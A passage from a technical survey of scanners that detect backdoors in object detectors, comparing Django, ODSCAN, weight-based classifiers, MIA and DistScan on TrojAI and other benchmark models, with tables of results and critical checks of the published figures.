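| B | 0.30 | 39% | 39% | 98% |
| C | 0.90 | 6% | 5% | 0% |

With the plain average, most of the gradient goes to box A, which may never flip. The effect is larger with a realistic number of boxes. Suppose 10 of the 84 boxes around an object respond to the trigger and have reached 0.30, while the rest are near 0. The ten responsive boxes get about 9% of the gradient under the plain average and 89% under the later curve.

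These figures come from treating the weights as constants when computing each gradient. Anyone implementing the method should probably do the same, and also check that σ shrinks. A wider curve lowers every weight, so an optimiser could reduce the loss by increasing σ without improving the patch.

The curve's exact shape seems to matter less than whether it has a peak. On 20 traffic-sign models, the Gaussian curve gave a ROC-AUC of 0.95, and the sharper Laplace curve gave 0.90.

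Once the search ends, Django measures the attack success rate (ASR) of the reconstructed patch. It worked best when it counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. Requiring more overlap (an IoU of 0.7 instead of 0.5) lowered accuracy for some architectures, possibly because the patch disturbs the box. Starting the search from a patch larger than 30×30 pixels led to more false alarms.

### How well Django works

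Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 TrojAI models, of which 100 were clean and 68 had backdoors. Half of the backdoors relabel objects and half make them disappear. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming the models for each dataset are split evenly among the architectures.

| Dataset and detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | ROC-AUC | Minutes per model |
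|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, SSD | 8 of 8 | 2 of 16 | 0.916 | 14 |
| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 16 | 0.875 | 35 |
| Traffic signs, DETR | 7 of 8 | 1 of 16 | 0.916 | 4 |
| DOTA, SSD | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 1.000 | 11 |
| DOTA, Faster R-CNN | 4 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 0.916 | 24 |
| COCO, SSD | 32 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 0.931 | 25 |

In total, Django caught 61 of 68 backdoored models and flagged 6 of 100 clean ones. Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.913, but the six values in their table average 0.926. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

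Django does less well on speed. Shen and colleagues give the time limit in TrojAI's thirteenth round as 30 minutes per model, which Django exceeds on one of the six combinations. NIST's description of the round gives a limit of 10 minutes, which Django meets on only one combination.

Shen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter, testing each version on 24 traffic-sign models, four clean and four backdoored per architecture.

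| Version | SSD | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Django | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Without the Gaussian focus loss | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Without the choice of class pairs | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

Both parts seem to help, but the evidence for each is weak. Four clean and four backdoored models make only 16 comparisons, so the drop from 0.875 to 0.750 means that two of the 16 changed. The last row also reflects speed as well as accuracy, because without the choice of pairs, every scan hit the one-hour limit that Shen and colleagues set, and they scored whatever the scanner had found by then. This version might have done much better with more time.

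Django was designed mainly to detect misclassification and disappearance attacks. In small tests with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, its ROC-AUC was 0.8 for appearance attacks and 0.9 for backdoors that use an ordinary object as the trigger. Django is less reliable when a backdoor produces the target class with low confidence.

### ODSCAN: searching for a moved box as a change of class

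ODSCAN covers all four effects, including relocation. It uses the detector's existing candidate boxes instead of picking a moved box's destination from about 2 billion possible boxes.

Cheng and colleagues treat a moved box as two changes of class, one on the object and one at the destination. If a trigger moves a car's box, the scanner can expose the backdoor by finding either the pair car–background or the pair background–car. It doesn't need the direction or distance of the move.

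This works only if there is a candidate box close to the destination. SSD has only 8,732 candidates, compared with 2 billion, but they are spread so evenly that almost any destination has one nearby. On the finest grid, neighbouring centres are 300/38 ≈ 7.9 pixels apart, and the default boxes are about 30 pixels across. The centre of any 30-pixel square on that grid is therefore at most 3.95 pixels from the nearest candidate's centre in each direction. In the worst case the two squares share 26.05² ≈ 679 square pixels out of a combined area of 1,121, which gives an IoU of 0.61. Boxes of other sizes and shapes may fit less well, but the coarser grids have larger default boxes, and the network's offsets can stretch a candidate to fit.

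Cheng and colleagues tested the coverage by drawing 100 random boxes on an image and comparing each with the candidate boxes of a clean SSD model. For most of the random boxes, the best match had an IoU above 0.5. The test used only one model, and coverage is probably less even in Faster R-CNN and DETR. Faster R-CNN passes only 300 proposals to its second stage, mostly in places that look like objects, and DETR has far fewer output slots than SSD has candidates.

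The scanner still has to find the right candidate, but it can do so during the search. Labels and positions come from the same network and are correlated, so a patch that pushes predictions towards "car" also raises the confidence of boxes near the destination. Cheng and colleagues show this on an SSD model with an appearance backdoor. After a few rounds of optimising over all background boxes, none was confident enough to reach the output, but some had slightly higher confidence than the rest. Focusing the optimisation on those boxes produced a patch with a high ASR.

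ODSCAN also saves time searching for the trigger's position by placing patches only on or near the victim object. In one TrojAI model, a trigger changes a traffic sign's label when placed on the sign but has no effect when far away. Other models respond to distant triggers, but Cheng and colleagues found that these triggers also work close up, so a search near the object should cover both cases.

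### ODSCAN: from random patches to a suspicious box

ODSCAN first chooses class pairs, as Django does, but it pastes random patches into the clean images before looking for leakage. Although a random patch is unlikely to set off the backdoor, it may share a colour or an edge with the real trigger and push the prediction partway towards the target class.

1. Take the clean images that contain a given class, and paste random patches on or near its objects, 30 times per class.
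2. Collect the candidate boxes that overlap an object of that class with an IoU of at least 0.5.
3. Average their class probabilities, and record the average for every other class.
4. Repeat for all classes, counting background as one of them, and keep the five pairs with the highest values.

In one backdoored model that relabels horses as bears, "bear" ranked second to "horse" on horse photographs. Cheng and colleagues chose to keep five pairs after testing 36 backdoored models, 12 each for misclassification, disappearance and appearance. Keeping two pairs retained the true one in 28 models, keeping five retained it in 35, and keeping ten did no better.

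ODSCAN then searches for a patch for each of the five pairs in two phases:

```
warm-up:       sum over the relevant boxes of  −log p_k
reweighting:   sum over the relevant boxes of  p_k · (−log p_k)
```

The relevant boxes are those that overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 if the victim is a real class, or less than 0.5 if the victim is background. The published formula also gives every other box a weight of −1, which penalizes patches that move those boxes towards the target class. In a search for a disappearance trigger, the formula as written would reward false objects elsewhere in the image, so a weight of 0 may be safer in a new implementation.

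The warm-up is needed because no box stands out at first. It treats all relevant boxes equally for 20 rounds and usually doesn't produce a working trigger. The reweighting phase then multiplies each box's loss by its current target-class probability for 10 more rounds. This gives more weight to boxes that have responded to the patch and less and less to the rest. In the example Cheng and colleagues plot, the loss falls only slightly during the warm-up and drops quickly after the switch.

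For the three boxes in the Django example, ODSCAN's reweighting gives box A 0.3% of the gradient, box B 70% and box C 30%. Like Django, ODSCAN ignores unresponsive boxes, but it gives more weight to boxes that have already flipped.

This calculation again treats the weight as a constant, which matters more here than for an ordinary average. The product −p log p increases as p goes from 0 to about 0.37, so if the gradient also passed through the weight, the optimiser could lower the loss by pushing weak boxes in the wrong direction, back towards 0.

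In a test with 12 clean and 12 backdoored models, ODSCAN caught 10 of the backdoored models with no warm-up, 11 with either 10 or 20 rounds of warm-up, and 9 with 30. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop at 30 to a long warm-up leaving too many boxes under consideration. Differences of one or two models could also be due to chance.

### ODSCAN: giving the patch a shape

Many TrojAI triggers work only in the right shape, and an ordinary mask tends to produce scattered pixels. ODSCAN therefore restricts the patch to a polygon. It starts with a small square, usually 5% to 10% of the image's width, and the optimiser can cut off its corners.

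Each cut takes two numbers. For the corner at the origin, the cut runs from the point (x₁, 0) on one edge to the point (0, y₁) on the other. A pixel at (x, y) stays in the patch if

```
y₁·x + x₁·y − x₁·y₁ > 0
```

For example, in a square 20 pixels wide with x₁ = 8 and y₁ = 6, the pixel at (2, 2) gives 12 + 16 − 48 = −20, so the cut removes it. The pixel at (10, 10) gives 60 + 80 − 48 = 92, so it stays. If x₁ and y₁ are both 20 and the other corners stay uncut, the patch is a triangle covering half the square. The four corners require eight numbers in total, which is enough to describe triangles, rectangles, trapezoids and many other polygons.

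A strict inequality has no useful gradient, because moving a cut slightly either changes nothing or flips a pixel from 0 to 1. ODSCAN replaces it with a smooth step, tanh(γv)/2 + 0.5, where v is the left-hand side of the inequality and γ sets the steepness. With γ = 10, a v of 0.1 gives 0.88 and a v of −0.1 gives 0.12. The scanner multiplies the four steps, so a pixel stays only if all four values are high. It then multiplies the result by an ordinary mask, which allows shapes that four cuts alone can't produce.

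With this constraint, ODSCAN produced a patch that looked much like the grey triangle on which Neural Cleanse had failed, and the patch worked on every validation image. Cheng and colleagues also planted triggers shaped like a hollow circle, a random polygon and a small traffic sign. Given the target class, the scanner found a patch with an ASR of 100% for each.

### ODSCAN: the final test

A reconstructed patch counts as evidence of a backdoor if its attack success rate is at least 0.6 and the detector's average confidence in the target class is at least 0.8.

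Cheng and colleagues set these values by running ODSCAN on TrojAI's training models. Some patches on clean detectors had an ASR between 0.6 and 0.7, so the first threshold alone would not rule them out, but few of them also produced high confidence.

Confidence alone would not separate the models either. When five reconstructed triggers were compared with five natural patches on clean models, average confidence was above 0.95 for the triggers and about 0.8 for the natural patches. The natural patches' average is therefore about equal to the second threshold, so the test depends on few of them passing both thresholds.

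The user can't always tell from a positive result what the backdoor does. If the scanner finds a patch for the car–background pair, the backdoor may erase cars or move their boxes. To find out which, the user can paste the patch into clean images and look for a new "car" box nearby.

### What each part of ODSCAN contributes

Cheng and colleagues removed ODSCAN's components one at a time on 12 clean and 12 backdoored traffic-sign models.

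| Version | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ODSCAN | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 449 |
| Without the choice of class pairs | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8,565 |
| Without the polygon mask | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 463 |
| Without reweighting | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 510 |
| Without the confidence threshold | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 444 |

The polygon mask has the clearest effect, since nearly half of the detections depend on it. This fits the explanation that only nearly exact copies of the triggers activate TrojAI's backdoors, and it suggests that the mask would help less with backdoors that rough copies can activate.

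Choosing class pairs makes the scan 19 times faster but hardly changes its accuracy. This supports the suspicion that Django's poor scores without this step were largely due to the one-hour limit. With the confidence threshold, the scan makes one fewer detection and raises three fewer false alarms. A buyer who can examine more suspects might prefer to leave the threshold out.

The number of backdoored models ODSCAN detects also depends on the size of the starting square. It detected 11 of 12 when the square was 6% of the image's width, 9 at 3%, 5 at 12% and 3 at 25%. Most planted triggers were between 5% and 10% of the image's width, so the best setting reflects how TrojAI built its models. A larger square could in principle contain the same trigger, but the search would have to get more pixels right.

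### Results by architecture and by attack

In its main test, ODSCAN correctly classified 94.7% of 265 TrojAI models. These figures follow from the rates Cheng and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 54 of 59 | 5 of 60 | 91.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 54 of 55 | 3 of 60 | 96.5% |
| DETR | 15 of 15 | 0 of 16 | 100% |

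The differences between architectures partly reflect the datasets. Accuracy on SSD models was 94.4% for COCO and 93.3% for aerial photographs but 84.4% for traffic signs, where Faster R-CNN also had its lowest result, 89.3%. All of the DETR models were trained on traffic signs, the hardest dataset for the other two architectures, so DETR's perfect score is more impressive than it looks, though it covers only 31 models. Average scan times ranged from 3 to 13 minutes, depending on the dataset and architecture.

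These models probably include some that Cheng and colleagues used to set the two thresholds, which would make the results somewhat optimistic.

The breakdown by attack was as follows.

| Effect | Backdoored models caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 50 of 52 | 96.2% |
| Disappearance | 44 of 47 | 93.6% |
| Appearance | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
| Relocation | 15 of 15 | 100% |

TrojAI's full-size relocations create two class changes, and the scanner has to find only one of them, even though relocation looks like the most complex of the four effects.

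ODSCAN missed two of the 31 appearance and relocation models, both of them appearance models. If misses fell at random, this would happen about 26% of the time, so the results don't show that relocation is easier to find than the other effects.

The score of 15 out of 15 may also be slightly too high. In a supplement, Cheng and colleagues describe a TrojAI relocation model that ODSCAN misses. Its trigger works well only when it covers the whole traffic sign, and a patch that covers part of the sign has an ASR of 50%. Elsewhere they describe a model with the same number as having an appearance backdoor, so one of the labels seems to be wrong. The totals by attack add up to 130 backdoored models, but those by architecture add up to 129. If the missed model belongs in the relocation group, the rate is 14 of 15 or 15 of 16, about the same as for disappearance, and full-size relocation would still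 not be the hardest case.

At least one of ODSCAN's two appearance misses happened because none of the 30 random patches per class looked enough like the trigger, so the true target class never appeared in the five pairs. With 500 patches per class, one was similar enough to reveal the class. A buyer with time to spare could run this longer version.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models of their own, usually 10 clean and 10 backdoored for each test.

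- ODSCAN's accuracy was 95% to 100% on backdoors triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together. It found a patch that resembled one of the objects.
- It caught all 30 SSD models in which one trigger had several effects, such as relabelling one object and adding another. Finding any one of the effects is enough.
- On SSD models trained on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, its accuracy was 95% for a backdoor that relabels pedestrians as cars.
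- Its accuracy was 95% to 100% on BadDet's global misclassification, although Wang and colleagues later found that it missed every scene-level backdoor they tried, including this type.

### What the search takes for granted

Django and ODSCAN are fast because they assume a lot about the trigger. If an assumption is wrong, the scanner usually finds no trigger and reports the model as clean.

Both scanners look for a compact patch with a fixed appearance. Shen and colleagues limit their claims to unchanging polygon triggers. Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on a trigger that spreads a random pattern over the whole image. The scanner identified the correct class pair, but its best patch had an attack success rate of only 10%. Without the polygon mask, the same search reached 100%. A cautious tester would therefore scan both with and without the mask, since using it helps the scanner find nearly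 half of the TrojAI backdoors in the ablation but makes it miss this one.

It is less clear how much variation within a patch ODSCAN can handle. Wang and colleagues describe it as searching for a patch in one solid colour, and write that it can't recover structured patterns such as a chessboard, even with 100 optimisation rounds instead of 30. But Cheng and colleagues describe a pattern with separate values for each pixel, and they recovered a trigger that looks like a traffic sign. Wang and colleagues may have run a different version of the program from the one in the ODSCAN paper. They also left the scanner to find everything itself, whereas Cheng and colleagues supplied the target class for the traffic-sign trigger. In a wider set of tests on PASCAL VOC, which added YOLOv8, DETR and three more of BadDet's attacks, Wang and colleagues measured a mean ROC-AUC of 0.58 for ODSCAN, not much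 better than chance.

Cheng and colleagues search near the victim object because they reason that a trigger that works from far away in many different scenes would require such heavy poisoning that the random patches would expose it. This is plausible for the TrojAI models they examined, but it doesn't rule out a trigger that works only at a distance, such as one that has to be in the sky or at the edge of the road. The missed traffic-sign model has the opposite problem, because its trigger is so local that being near the object isn't enough.

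Both scanners also need a specific victim class and target class, which scene-level attacks may not have. They need clean images of the victim class too, so a buyer who has no photographs of a rare class can't test whether it is a victim without finding some elsewhere.

Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion in general can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target class, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. They also say that it takes a lot of computation and needs careful tuning.

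A tester can relax some of these assumptions by scanning again with more random patches, other patch widths or no polygon mask, but each extra scan raises the chance that a natural patch on a clean detector will pass the final test. If a single scan flags 6% of clean models, four scans with independent errors would flag 1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 22% of them. The real figure is probably lower, because errors on the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. The tester should still run the whole series on known clean detectors before relying on the usual thresholds.

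## Scanning without reconstructing a trigger

A scanner that doesn't search for a trigger doesn't have to guess the trigger's shape, size or position, but it must find some other trace of the poisoning. Researchers have tried three such traces, and each requires something that Django and ODSCAN don't need.

| Trace | What the tester needs | Which detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual weights | the weights, plus dozens of similar detectors already known to be clean or backdoored | any |
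| Disagreement between the two stages | the scores from both stages and, in the published version, triggered images | two-stage only |
| Shifted class frequencies | the candidate boxes, clean images and the class counts of the training data | one-stage and two-stage |

### Learning from the weights of known models

In weight analysis, the tester collects models known to be clean or backdoored, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights, and applies it to the suspect model.

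In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to detect backdoors from the size of a model's weights, using image classifiers from TrojAI's eleventh round. The average size gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, although one might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small patch. Accuracy rose to 64% when they gave a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) the size of each layer's weights separately. The weights evidently held some information about the backdoor, but there was no good explanation of why these features worked.

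Their own method looks at individual weights and handles each architecture separately.

1. List the weights of every reference model in the same order.
2. If the models all started from the same pretrained network, subtract that network's weights, so that only the changes from later training remain. Rescale each block of weights to a common spread.
3. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored models on held-out examples.
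4. Within those blocks, calculate a ROC-AUC for each weight on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights whose values are furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a learned factor, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability that the model has a backdoor.

Step 1 can go wrong because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so weight number 500 in one may not correspond to weight number 500 in the other. Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the weights in each block by value. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 in one case where the classifiers were trained from random starting weights. It lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 in another case, where the classifiers shared a pretrained network and their neurons were probably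 still in matching order. A tester therefore has to know how the suspect model was initialised.

Two related methods use a model's outputs instead of its weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces MNTD, which trains many small reference models, called shadow models. The backdoored ones have randomly chosen triggers and settings to cover many kinds of attack. MNTD then optimises 10 query inputs together with a classifier that takes the models' outputs on those inputs. It averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on image, speech, text and tabular models, and a hardened version still reached about 0.90 against an attacker who knew how it worked. None of these models was an object detector. ULP (Universal Litmus Patterns) also feeds a model optimised images and classifies the outputs.

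In the first tests on detectors, Hossain and Oates (2022, *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*) compressed the weights in each detector's last 30 layers and used a form of matrix factorisation to split them into a few underlying components. A random forest then classified the components. The method reached a promising ROC-AUC of 0.89 with 144 of TrojAI's SSD and R-CNN detectors for training and another 144 for testing.

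### Why the reference detectors have to be similar

Those 288 detectors came from TrojAI's tenth round. The thirteenth round also used detectors, but weight analysis did much worse on it. The table compares the main results, with ODSCAN for reference. Reese and colleagues report the results of the other TrojAI teams. The histogram and gradient methods are from SRI, and the layer statistics are from a team called ICSI.

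| Method | ROC-AUC, round 10 | ROC-AUC, round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on individual weights | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.89 | – |
| Histograms of weights and eigenvalues | 0.88 | – |
| Gradients of the weights on triggered images | – | 0.51 |
| Statistics of each layer (mean, spread, norms and others) | – | 0.75 |
| ODSCAN | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The tenth round had two architectures, one dataset and two kinds of attack, so a suspect detector closely resembled the reference detectors. The thirteenth had more of each, and the triggers in its test models differed from those in its training models. Huster and colleagues blame this difference in triggers for their method's failure. But a new trigger alone doesn't always make the method fail. It reached a ROC-AUC between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorted weights when they trained it on small clothing classifiers with one trigger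 and tested it on classifiers with another.

The number of reference models probably mattered too. Huster and colleagues find that their method generally needs about 50 per architecture. They had an average of 72 in the tenth round and only 40 in the thirteenth.

Large detectors make this shortage worse because they have so many weights that some will separate the two groups by chance. With 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has roughly one chance in a thousand of having an ROC-AUC of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. Cheng and colleagues put SSD at 35 million weights and Faster R-CNN at 44 million, so tens of thousands of irrelevant weights would look this informative, far more than the 1,000 the method keeps. Choosing 25 blocks first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

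A backdoor may also be harder to detect in a large network. If a network needs most of its capacity for its main task, planting a backdoor disturbs weights that the task depends on. If the network has spare capacity, training can spread the backdoor over many small weight changes. Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They warn that the models also differed in architecture, and that larger models give the classifier more features to overfit.

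The layer statistics did best among the weight methods in the thirteenth round, possibly because layer averages generalize to unfamiliar models better than single weights do. Calculating them for the whole test set took about 34 hours, compared with less than an hour for each of six other rounds.

MNTD and ULP had the same trouble with unfamiliar detectors. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested both on TrojAI's detectors by cross-validation, where each detector takes a turn as a test case. The average ROC-AUC was 0.73 for MNTD and 0.61 for ULP. MNTD reached 0.91 on Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO, which had all learned the same objects. On the synthetic traffic signs, where each model learned a different small set drawn from thousands of signs, it scored between 0.58 and 0.66. These figures may slightly understate how well both methods can work, because there seem to have been only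 15 models per architecture for aerial photographs, so each classifier learned from about 12.

Reese and colleagues also describe a weight test, developed by a team at the University of California San Diego, that can work without reference models. It sums the final layer's weights for each class and checks whether one sum is unusually large. If a trigger turns every kind of object into the target class, the network has to map a very wide range of features to that class, so the weights for that class grow. A backdoor that only relabels horses as bears is much less likely to make the sum for "bear" unusually large, so the test suits few of the attacks on detectors.

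When weight analysis flags a detector, it gives the buyer a probability but no trigger to paste into an image to confirm the result. Its advantage is speed. Cheng and colleagues say that MNTD and ULP scan a model in a few seconds once they are trained. Someone who receives hundreds of detectors built the same way could scan them all with weight analysis and then run trigger inversion on the suspicious ones, as Reese and colleagues also suggest. A buyer with a single detector from an unknown source would have to train dozens of similar detectors before using weight analysis.

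### Disagreement between the two stages

Module Inconsistency Analysis (MIA), described in Xianda Zhang's *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), looks for conflicts between modules of a single detector. It relies on the fact that Faster R-CNN evaluates each region twice, first in the region proposal network and then in the classification head. If a backdoor affects only the head, a trigger on a person might leave the proposal network's output unchanged while the head labels the region as background.

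For proposal i, let r_i be the score from the proposal network and p_i the score from the head. The method is

```
s_i = |r_i − p_i|
μ   = average of all s_i above a small threshold ε
flag the detector if μ > θ
```

The proposal network outputs one object score, while the head outputs a probability for each class, so an implementer has to decide how to compare them. The simplest choice for p_i is the head's total probability for all object classes. If the proposal network gives a region an object score of 0.95 and the head assigns 0.90 to background, p_i is 0.10 and s_i is 0.85. If the head instead assigns 0.03 to background, p_i is 0.97 and s_i is 0.02, which the threshold ε would normally remove.

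Xianda Zhang tested four two-stage detectors, training five clean versions of each and five with a backdoor that makes objects disappear. With θ set to 0.58, MIA separated the clean average from the backdoored average for all four detectors.

| Detector | Average μ, clean | Average μ, backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
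| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The published algorithm takes triggered images as input, although the paper describes a defender who has only clean ones. The results therefore show that the stages disagree once the trigger is present, which a buyer without the trigger can't check. The buyer could use a patch reconstructed by trigger inversion, but MIA would then be a test of that patch rather than a standalone scanner.

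The method can't work on SSD, YOLO or DETR, because they have no proposal stage and so no second judgement to compare.

Even in Faster R-CNN, some backdoors should cause little disagreement between the two stages. If a trigger makes the detector label a car as a bus, both stages still find an object, so the score barely changes with the simple choice of p_i above. A backdoor in the layers that the stages share could also make both miss the object.

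#### The repair step

MIA also includes a way to remove the backdoor. The tester finds the module with the highest inconsistency, resets its weights to random values, and fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images with random flips and colour changes. The table gives mAP on COCO in percent.

| Detector | Triggered images: before | Fine-tuning only | Reset and fine-tuning | Clean images: before | Fine-tuning only | Reset and fine-tuning |
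|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| With a feature pyramid | 9.5 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 | 16.4 | 30.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 | 17.1 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

Resetting the module helps much more than fine-tuning alone. Xianda Zhang describes this as a 90% improvement in backdoor removal, which seems to refer to the relative difference between the two mAP values (28.5 is 91% more than 14.9), not to the number of backdoors removed.

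The repair also reduces accuracy more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives the loss on clean data as less than 4%, but the table shows drops of 5.2 to 7.6 points from the original detectors. The summary's figure is correct only when the comparison is with the fine-tuned detectors.

Each repaired detector has exactly the same mAP on triggered and clean images, both overall and separately for small, medium and large objects. This is also odd, because the patch covers part of every object and would normally cause some small difference. Someone should repeat these measurements before anyone relies on the repair.

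It is also unclear how the tester would identify the module to reset. The difference between two scores is the same whichever one is wrong, so the tester can't determine from s_i alone whether the backdoor is in the proposal network or the head.

### Shifted class frequencies

DistScan, the scanner by Wang and colleagues, relies on a detector learning how common each class is. If 60% of the annotated objects in the training data are cars, about 60% of a clean detector's candidate boxes should be cars. Poisoning changes how often certain labels appear in the training data, and they find that this shifts the mix of classes among the candidate boxes even on images without a trigger.

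The scanner runs the detector on clean images, collects the predictions from before NMS and drops those with a confidence below 0.0005. It counts how many of the rest belong to each class and divides by the total to get a distribution B. It then compares B with R, the class frequencies in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

```
M        = (B + R) / 2
JS(B, R) = ½ · Σ_c B_c · log(B_c / M_c) + ½ · Σ_c R_c · log(R_c / M_c)
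```

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The calculation compares each distribution with the average of both, so the result stays finite even if the detector never predicts one of the classes.

Suppose 60% of the objects in a dataset are cars, 30% are people and 10% are bicycles. The tester collects 10,000 candidate boxes from each of two detectors, one clean and one with a backdoor that makes it label other objects as people. The counts are invented, and the logarithm is natural.

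| | Car | Person | Bicycle | JS divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Clean detector | 5,800 | 3,100 | 1,100 | 0.0002 |
| Backdoored detector | 4,500 | 4,700 | 800 | 0.0154 |

For the backdoored detector, M is 52.5% cars, 38.5% people and 9% bicycles. The first sum in the formula is 0.0150 and the second is 0.0158, so their average is 0.0154. That is about 60 times the clean detector's value, so a threshold of 0.005, for example, would separate the two.

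The direction of the shift can also help identify the attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BadDet's misclassification and appearance attacks made the target class more frequent, and its disappearance attack made the vanishing class less frequent. The two Detector Collapse attacks, Sponge and Blinding, shifted many classes at once.

DistScan depends on accurate class counts. A seller who planted a backdoor could publish false counts that match the detector's shifted predictions. Counts from a well-known public dataset are safer, provided the detector was trained on it.

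#### Why Faster R-CNN needs cropped objects

For YOLOv5, the tester can use randomly chosen ordinary photographs. But on Faster R-CNN models trained on PASCAL VOC, such photographs gave an average accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 96.3% for images that each show one cropped object. The tester uses 10 crops per class, all the same size.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. YOLOv5 learns to classify boxes across a full image, while Faster R-CNN's head learns from features pooled from individual proposals. A crop of a single object is therefore more like the head's training inputs than a whole street scene is.

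It is slightly surprising that this works, because the crops contain equal numbers of every class, unlike the training data. The low confidence threshold may be the reason. Most predictions that pass it have low confidence, and such predictions probably follow the class frequencies learned in training.

DistScan's accuracy can depend heavily on that threshold. Faster R-CNN's head scores every proposal for every class, so without a threshold all classes have the same count and accuracy is 50%. On Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO, accuracy was 95.4% with a threshold of 0.0005 but only 67.6% with 0.001. Accuracy on YOLOv5 was far less sensitive, averaging above 90% at every threshold tested.

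#### Why DistScan ignores box positions

DistScan discards the position and size of every candidate box. Wang and colleagues explain that class frequencies have a natural reference in the training data, while positions have none. Where boxes fall depends heavily on which photographs the tester uses, so it would be hard to say what a clean detector's boxes should look like.

### DistScan, MIA and ODSCAN on the same detectors

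Wang and colleagues compared the three scanners on 288 detectors. The attacks were Sponge, Blinding and BadDet's global misclassification (GMA), all of them scene-level. Each combination of dataset and architecture had 18 clean models and 18 backdoored with each attack. Half of the models in each comparison were clean, so chance accuracy is 50%. The accuracies are for each scanner's best threshold.

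| Attack and dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN | MIA, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, VOC | 100% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Sponge, COCO | 100% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Blinding, VOC | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 0.79 |
| Blinding, COCO | 97.2% | 94.4% | 77.8% | 0.60 |
| GMA, VOC | 100% | 91.7% | 86.1% | 0.91 |
| GMA, COCO | 91.7% | 100% | 58.3% | 0.40 |

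ODSCAN has no column because its accuracy was 50% in all 12 settings. It flagged none of the 288 models.

MIA's ROC-AUC under Sponge was 0.00, which means that every backdoored detector had a lower inconsistency score than every clean one. With 18 detectors of each kind, the odds of this happening by chance are about one in nine billion. An uninformative score would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.5. MIA's accuracy was 50% only because it flags unusually high scores. Flagging low ones would have separated the two groups perfectly.

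Wang and colleagues say that Sponge affects both the boxes and the labels and so removes the conflict that MIA detects. This is consistent with Sponge models scoring below clean ones. Flagging low scores instead of high ones wouldn't work for every detector, because backdoored models scored higher than clean ones under Blinding and under GMA on VOC. A tester could flag unusual scores in either direction, but would need clean detectors to learn the normal range, and nobody seems to have tested this. The tests assume that the defender has no triggered images, so Wang and colleagues presumably ran MIA on clean images, which isn't how its published algorithm works.

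The backdoors in this comparison were unusually strong. Wang and colleagues kept only models whose mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was above 0.6 on clean images and fell below 0.05 with the trigger. This rule would exclude a backdoor that hides one class out of 80, because it would hardly lower mAP.

In their wider test on VOC, with 360 more models, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.87 for DistScan, 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan was best in each of the 18 new settings. Its mean was 0.97 in the first comparison, so attacks on single objects and the added architectures (YOLOv8 and DETR) seem to be harder for it. MIA's mean isn't directly comparable with the other two because it presumably covers only the three settings that appear to involve a two-stage detector.

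DistScan looks like the better choice for scene-level attacks, but these results don't show that it should replace ODSCAN. ODSCAN did well on TrojAI's detectors, which DistScan's tests don't include. ODSCAN's failure on GMA also conflicts with the good results of Cheng and colleagues. They used synthetic traffic signs, while Wang and colleagues used VOC and COCO, and both groups tested only one architecture in common, Faster R-CNN. The disagreement could therefore come from the data, the triggers or the way each group ran ODSCAN.

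DistScan's tests don't include SSD. Like YOLOv5, SSD learns from full images, so random photographs would be the natural choice for scanning it. But it also gives every candidate box a score for every class, as Faster R-CNN's head does, so the confidence threshold might matter just as much. A tester would first have to find a suitable threshold using SSD models known to be clean or backdoored.

### Backdoors that only move boxes

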